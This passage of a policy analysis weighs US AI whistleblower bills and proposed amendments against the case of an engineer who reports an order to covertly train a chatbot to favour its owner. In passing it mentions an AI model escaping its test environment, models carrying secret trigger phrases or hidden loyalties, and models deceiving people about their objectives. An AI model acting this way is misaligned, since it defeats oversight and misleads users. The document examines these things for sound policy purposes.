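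An xAI employee might also worry about how federal agencies would treat her report. Musk has spent more than $445 million supporting Republican candidates, according to Begeek, and the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in 2026. Neither fact shows that the FTC would ignore her report, but sending it to both the FTC and a member of Congress would reduce the risk of its being ignored.

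### The five cases side by side

| Case | Security vulnerability | Federal-law limb | Danger limb | Best recipient | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant favours the owner's brands | No | Strong, unless the shop clearly discloses the preference | Only if the products are dangerous | FTC | Customers may expect a shop to promote its own goods |
| Model sold to an agency as neutral | No | Strong if the company misled the agency in writing | Only if safety depends on the agency's use of it | The agency's inspector general | The agency might have paid anyway |
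| Chatbot favours a candidate | No | Uncertain, but much better if the campaign asked for the slant | Very weak | Members of Congress from both parties, and the FEC if the campaign was involved | The First Amendment |
| Cyber or military model obeys the owner's secret instructions | Only if it could expose advanced AI to theft | Good if the company misled a government customer | Strong, unless the customers agreed to the arrangement | The Defense Department's inspector general | The harm depends on someone using the secret phrase |
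| Grok in 2025 | Very weak | Good for the February instruction, weak for most of the rest | Very weak | FTC and a member of Congress | xAI published many of its prompts, and no report shows an order to favour Musk |

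## How other federal proposals would change the answer

No other federal proposal would clearly protect the engineer who reports the order to flatter the owner. The Senate amendment to the defence bill is almost the same as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so it has the same weaknesses. Some broader bills could help her indirectly by requiring AI developers to be open with auditors or the government, because a company that violated that requirement by hiding the slant would be breaking federal law. Most of the changes that advocates want would help a worker who has already reported something the bill covers, but would not extend the bill to cover the order.

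### The defence bill amendment

On 24 June 2026 Grassley and Coons submitted Senate amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the bill authorising defence spending for fiscal year 2027. Congress passes a defence authorisation every year, so members try to attach smaller proposals to it, and Sayidali and colleagues thought this route gave the whistleblower protections their best chance of a vote. The amendment had many competitors, as the Congressional Record (2026) lists 541 amendments for that day alone, numbered 6020 to 6560.

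The Record lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", which means that a senator could call it up later, not that the Senate rejected it. Many such amendments never get a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) shows new cosponsors joining two other waiting amendments in July.

Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those in Grassley's bill. If so, it would protect the same kinds of reports, and the engineer would again have to argue that the company was deceiving consumers.

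They also write that the amendment strengthens the bill by covering contractors as well as employees and providing meaningful remedies. This is puzzling, because the U.S. Senate bill already covers independent contractors and offers reinstatement and double back pay. The claim would make more sense if "contractors" meant the staff of other firms that work for the developer. Developers often hire outside companies to supply the people who rate a model's answers, and a rater might see a marking guide that rewards praise for the owner. Under the original bill, the outside company could not punish her for reporting the guide, but the developer could ask for her to be taken off the project, because it does not pay her. Protecting her from the developer would be an improvement, but the amendment is nearly identical to the bill, so it probably doesn't do this.

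It is unclear whether the amendment reached the final defence bill. After each chamber writes its version, members of the armed services committees negotiate a compromise, and they can drop provisions that one chamber approved or add some that neither did. By early December 2026 there was no public confirmation that the negotiated bill contained the amendment or anything similar. Grassley's attempt in late September to pass his separate bill suggests that he was not counting on the amendment. A year earlier, negotiators left a plan to override state AI laws out of the previous defence bill even though President Trump supported it.

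The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) got further than the AI bill. The Senate passed it in May 2026, but the House would still have to pass it. It would amend the law protecting defence contractors' staff so that it covers "a protected individual" instead of "an employee". That law already covers abuse of authority connected with a defence contract, which the AI bill leaves out. It defines such abuse as an arbitrary use of authority that is inconsistent with the Defense Department's mission or with the successful performance of the contract. If the Pentagon had bought a model, secretly training it to favour the owner's other businesses could well fit this definition. This would not help the engineer, because her chatbot is not a defence product.

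### The Great American AI Act draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a House discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft leaves the bill number and committee blank. Lau and colleagues say it would place new duties on the largest developers. Its first title covers the governance of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, and includes a subtitle on transparency rules, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

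For AI workers in general, the important question is whether the House draft protects reports of danger or only reports of legal violations. Sayidali and colleagues treat protection for reporting dangers as the defining feature of Grassley's bill, and they count the House draft as a substantial step forward only "to an extent". This suggests that the draft protects mainly reports of violations, but doesn't settle it. Such a limit would matter in a case they describe, where an employee foresees that a model could break out of its testing environment, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026 before it reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If no law forbids running the test, an employee who warns the government about it has no violation to report. They note that most state laws have the same gap, with New York's as the exception.

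The supporters' letter in the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows that many of Grassley's allies would see this as a serious loss. It would mainly hurt someone like the employee who reports a secret phrase in a military model, since danger is her best argument. The engineer would lose less, because an order to praise a businessman is probably not a danger in the bill's sense.

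A greater risk for the engineer is that the House draft might protect only reports that a company had broken the draft's own rules. She would then be unable to use her best argument, consumer deception under the FTC Act, and would have to show that the order broke one of the new duties.

Those duties might resemble the ones in California's SB 53, which also regulates the largest developers. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish information including its intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. None of this requires a company to disclose whose interests the model favours, so if the federal rules were similar, the chief executive could leave the slant out of the documentation without breaking them. SB 53 also forbids certain false or misleading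 statements, but only about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it.

A law requiring the company to describe how it wants its model to behave would help the engineer much more. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long descriptions voluntarily. If federal law required every large developer to publish one and keep it accurate, an undisclosed instruction to favour the owner would be an omission from a legally required document. She would no longer need to prove what ordinary users expect from a chatbot.

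Independent verification could help her even if the published documents were vague. Laws that require audits often forbid companies to mislead the auditor, as Sarbanes-Oxley does for public companies. If the House draft contained a similar rule and a verifier asked what the company had trained the model to do, hiding the order would itself be a violation. But a verifier checking the company's plans for preventing disasters may have no reason to ask how the model talks about the owner.

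Company size also matters, because a small developer might have no duties under the House draft, while Grassley's bill applies to employers of any size.

The engineer would be best off if Congress enacted both Grassley's bill and the House draft. Grassley's bill covers "any" violation of federal law connected with AI, so it would cover breaches of the new duties. If she knew the company had lied to a verifier, she would then have a much clearer violation to report than consumer deception. If Congress enacted only the House draft, she might be worse off than under Grassley's bill alone.

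### Three broader AI bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy before releasing them. The department could demand a model's weights, its code and details of its training, and a company that did not comply would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

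The bill focuses on disasters, but it directs the government to look for, among other things, models that deceive people about their real objectives. A model the company had trained to favour the owner and to deny doing so would come close to that description, but one that merely praised the owner would not, because it would have no concealed plan of its own. The testers would at least have a realistic chance of finding the slant, since they could obtain the model's parameters and training data, which is roughly what the successful teams had in the hidden-objectives experiment.

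The bill covers testing, not retaliation, so the engineer would still need a whistleblower law to keep her job. With Grassley's bill also in force, she would have a strong case if the department had asked for the training instructions and the chief executive had told staff to withhold the one about the owner. If the department had not asked for them, the chief executive's order would probably not breach the testing rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), members of both chambers proposed further bills that month on testing before release and on the ability to shut down the most powerful systems. Those bills would also raise the question of what the company had to hand over.

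Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft is closer to the subject because it would require independent audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias. An auditor might compare how a model describes Republicans and Democrats, which could expose a slant towards a candidate, but would have little reason to compare how it describes rival businessmen. The draft would help an employee most if she learned that the company had shown the auditor a clean version of the model while the public used a slanted one. Even a politically slanted model might not be audited, because an ordinary chatbot may not count as a high-risk system.

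Representative Ted Lieu, who also sponsors the House version of the whistleblower bill, described a package in late 2025 that would protect whistleblowers, penalise AI fraud, and require developers to test their language models and disclose the results. He left out government testing of models because he wanted a package that a divided Congress could pass. If the package repeats the whistleblower wording he has already sponsored, the engineer's case would not change. The disclosure rule would help only if developers had to test for favouritism or publish every result. Otherwise, a company could comply by testing its model for dangerous abilities and publishing those results honestly, even if the model flattered the owner.

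### Deleting "failure to appropriately respond"

Of the changes Gitau and colleagues propose, deleting this phrase would most strengthen the part of the bill about danger. An employee who reported a secret phrase in a military model would not have to argue about whether a company can "fail to respond" to a danger it created, and neither would the engineer whose chatbot hides the fire risk of the owner's heaters. The deletion would change nothing for the basic order.

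The sponsors seem to have chosen the phrase deliberately. When Senator Chris Coons's office announced the bill, it described the second kind of protected report as one about "failures to respond to substantial dangers". That summary leaves out "appropriately" but keeps the idea that someone must have neglected a danger. The sponsors may not want to give that idea up.

A smaller change might satisfy them. The bill could cover reports that someone caused a substantial and specific danger or failed to respond to it, which would remove the doubt about deliberate wrongdoing. Or it could make an appropriate response a defence that the company must prove. A worker would then not lose protection just because she did not know about an investigation the company had kept quiet, and a company that had dealt with the danger properly could still defend itself.

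### Adding state AI laws

Gitau and colleagues would also protect reports that a company has broken a state law related to AI. They point out that the federal civil service law protects reports of a violation of "any law" without distinguishing federal from state.

Most state AI laws are about catastrophic risk, discrimination or labelling, and would not cover the order. California's AB 2013 is more promising. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train a system, including how that data serves the system's intended purpose. It covers fine-tuning as well as initial training. Suppose the team writes 5,000 sample answers that praise the owner, trains the model on them and leaves them out of the summary. The engineer could reasonably believe that the company had broken AB 2013, even if nobody could show that a consumer had been misled. The company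 would reply that the law requires only a high-level summary and that 5,000 examples are a tiny part of the training data.

This amendment would do little if Congress also overrode state AI laws, as Obernolte has tried to do. Congress could easily end up negotiating the two proposals together.

### Refusing the order and helping a colleague

Federal civil servants already have a right to refuse illegal orders. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting AI workers who refuse a directive they reasonably believe would require them to violate federal law or a state AI law.

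Their wording might not protect the engineer, because it covers a refusal only if the directive would "require the covered individual to violate" the law, which seems to mean that the worker herself would be breaking it. Training a model to praise someone is not illegal. The deception happens later, when the company offers the slanted model to the public and hides the slant. The company could therefore argue that the engineer refused a lawful task. A colleague who refused to write the misleading documentation would have a much better claim. Congress could avoid this problem by protecting anyone who refuses to take part in conduct that she reasonably believes is an AI violation. That wording would also cover dangers, which the proposed wording does not.

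The same amendment would protect a worker who lawfully helps a colleague make a report. This could matter if the engineer heard the order at a meeting and asked a colleague, who had kept the written instruction, to confirm it. The existing bill protects people who assist an investigation, but the colleague might have helped before one began.

### Outside evaluators

Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to researchers who test a developer's models but aren't paid by it. Their proposal would cover anyone given access to a non-public AI system, or related safety information, under a written agreement. It would also ban retaliation by any organisation that can influence that person's work for the developer, whether or not it pays her. The developer could not lawfully end such a tester's access because she reported a hidden loyalty.

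They compare the evaluators' problem to Lawson v. FMR (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects the employees of a public company's private contractors, but the comparison is weaker than they suggest. The workers in Lawson alleged retaliation by their own employers, and the AI bill already covers an evaluator whose own organisation fires her. It does not protect her against the developer, which is her organisation's client or partner. Congress would be going further than Lawson did if it added that protection.

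Such a change could also discourage developers from giving outsiders access. A company would have to consider whether it could end a partnership with an evaluator who had once complained, even for a good reason. But if a company won't let outsiders test its models because it fears complaints, the public probably needs those tests more.

The amendment would help only modestly with hidden loyalties. An evaluator who can only question the model would be unlikely to find a concealed slant, and the order to build it in would normally stay inside the company. The amendment would matter more if evaluators could see training data or read internal messages, as the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 might be able to.

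### Money and other remedies

The proposal on equity would add "equity or equity-like compensation" to the back pay that the bill doubles. This would settle how to treat shares the engineer would have received had she kept her job. Their treatment made a difference of up to $400,000 in the earlier example.

The National Whistleblower Center supports the bill, and its *AIWPA Statement* (2025) calls the existing remedy "fully make-whole." It argues that double back pay serves much the same purpose as punitive damages without their heavy burden of proof. Gitau and colleagues argue, in effect, that the remedy is inadequate because it covers only 20% to 30% of a worker's real loss. Their own figures for Anthropic do not obviously support that range. If equity makes up 44% to 57% of an engineer's pay, then salary makes up 43% to 56%, and doubling the salary alone would return 86% to 112% of what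 she would have earned in that period. The shortfall becomes much larger if the shares rise sharply in value or if she also loses shares from earlier years. That can easily happen at a fast-growing AI company, so the amendment is still sensible, and it would cost nothing to a company that never retaliates.

Gitau and colleagues suggest several other changes that would help any AI whistleblower:

| Proposed change | What it would do | What it would mean for the engineer |
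|---|---|---|
| Presumption of retaliation | Treat a punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the company shows otherwise | Easier proof if the company fires her quickly, but it could wait until day 91 |
| Civil fines | Up to $10,000 for a person and 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation, per violation | A company with revenue of $5 billion could pay $50 million, about 100 times the $480,000 she might recover in the earlier example |
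| Criminal penalties | Up to one year in prison for deliberate retaliation, or five if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger | The chief executive could be personally liable |
| Ban on impeding reports | Forbid confidentiality agreements that could reasonably seem to prohibit reporting | The company could not use a broad agreement to frighten her into silence |
| Early court orders | Let the authorities ask a court to protect a worker while the case continues | She might keep her job during the dispute |
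| Visa protection | Count the withdrawal of a worker's visa sponsorship as retaliation, and allow her to stay and work for up to two years at a time | Essential if she is a foreign worker whose right to stay depends on the company |

The visa proposal addresses a problem that back pay can't solve. A foreign worker who loses a sponsored job usually has no more than 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The Labor Department also has 60 days for its first investigation, so she could win her case after leaving the country.

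The criminal penalties are the hardest part to justify in a case involving a hidden loyalty, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the bill protects a report of the order, and it would be harsh to imprison an executive for guessing wrong. However, the proposed offence applies only to someone who acts "knowingly and willfully", which would probably protect an executive who had honestly relied on legal advice.

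### Going public as a last resort

Gitau and colleagues would protect a worker who goes public in three situations: if she has already reported the problem and nobody has acted adequately within a reasonable time, if there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health, or if she reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The protection would not cover classified information.

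The engineer might use the first. If the FTC had done nothing for a year, she could tell a newspaper and keep her protection, as long as she still reasonably believed the order was an AI violation. The parties could dispute what counts as a reasonable time, because agencies investigate in private and she might not know whether the FTC was investigating.

As drafted, the conditions don't make going to the press a last resort. They refer to "internal or external channels", so a worker could argue that only one of the two needs to have failed. An engineer whose chief executive gave the order could easily say that reporting inside the company was futile, and go to a newspaper without trying the FTC or Congress. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is stricter. It generally expects a worker to report to the authorities first, unless the public is in imminent danger or a report to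 them is unlikely to work or would expose her to retaliation. Replacing "or" with "and" in the American proposal would bring it closer to the directive and would probably make it easier to pass.

### A category for concealed changes

None of these amendments would let the engineer safely report the basic order. For that, Congress would have to add a new kind of AI violation. It could be worded as follows, though no member of Congress is known to have proposed this language: "a deliberate and material change to the behaviour of an AI system, made to favour the interests of the developer, its owners or its officers over those of the system's users, and concealed from those users."

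The engineer could show that the change was deliberate, since the chief executive ordered it, and that the company concealed it, since he told staff to leave it out of the documentation. It would be harder to show that the change was "material". If that meant likely to affect what people buy, as in consumer protection law, praise for the owner might not qualify here either. The law could instead define a material change as one that a reasonable user would want to know about before relying on the system's answers. This change would probably meet that definition, because most people who ask a chatbot about a businessman would want to know that he had arranged for a favorable answer.

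This category would also protect an employee who reported that the owner secretly controlled a military model, without requiring her to prove how likely an attack was. It would not cover a model that had become biased toward its owner by accident, as may have happened with Grok when it searched for Musk's opinions. It is unclear whether the category would protect an employee who reported the February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk, because anyone could read that instruction but few users knew it was there. Congress could resolve this by requiring a notice that ordinary users are likely to see.

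Like the rest of the bill, the new category would only bar a company from punishing the worker who reported the change. That makes it a smaller step than regulating what chatbots say and gives the company a weaker First Amendment objection.

### Objections

Employers would complain that the boundary is vague. Developers change their models constantly, usually without telling users, and nearly every change benefits the company in some way. Training a chatbot to be more engaging may keep people talking longer than is good for them, and a worker could argue that this favours the developer's interests over users' interests. Companies also have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as how they detect people who want help with weapons. The illustrative wording excludes such security measures because they don't favour the owner over the user in any ordinary sense, but training for engagement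 is a hard case. Congress could make the category clearer by limiting it to changes that affect how a system describes or recommends the owner, his businesses and his political allies, but that would leave out loyalties that nobody had thought of.

Employees might also report ordinary disagreements about political bias. An engineer who thought the model favored one party might present a routine decision as secret bias. The requirement that the change be deliberate, concealed and in the owner's interests would exclude many of these complaints, but not all, because an owner's political opinions are hard to separate from his interests.

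Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that the number of claims would be manageable. According to Gitau and colleagues, Grassley and another senator complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. If those were roughly all the cases since the law passed in 2002, there were about 200 a year across every company it covered. The AI industry employs far fewer people than those companies. The dismissals also show that the department can reject many claims, although Grassley thought it was rejecting too many.

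Trade secrets are a more serious concern if Congress allows public disclosure. A report to the FTC stays mostly confidential, and freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets. A newspaper story could reveal training methods to competitors, and the company could not undo the damage if the worker was mistaken. The law could reduce this risk by protecting only the disclosure of information needed to expose the wrongdoing. The engineer could explain, without publishing the company's training code, that the chief executive had ordered the slant.

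The new category would also burden employers in less visible ways. Managers might hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who had complained about the model, and companies would need lawyers to review more of their decisions. Every whistleblower law has these effects, but the 90-day presumption and revenue-based fines would increase them. The burden would be heavier for small developers than for large ones, since legal fees do not shrink with the size of the company.

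The Senate may be the greatest obstacle, because each new category gives someone another reason to object if Grassley tries again for unanimous consent. Senators have also been wary of AI measures attached to larger bills. In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to strip the ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill. That vote was about state power, not whistleblowers, but it shows that attaching a measure to an important bill does not guarantee that it will pass. Supporters of Grassley's bill could reasonably decide to pass the existing text first and leave hidden loyalties for later. But Congress seldom returns quickly to a subject it thinks it has dealt with, and a company could meanwhile argue in court that because the law mentions dangers and violations, Congress left hidden loyalties out on purpose.
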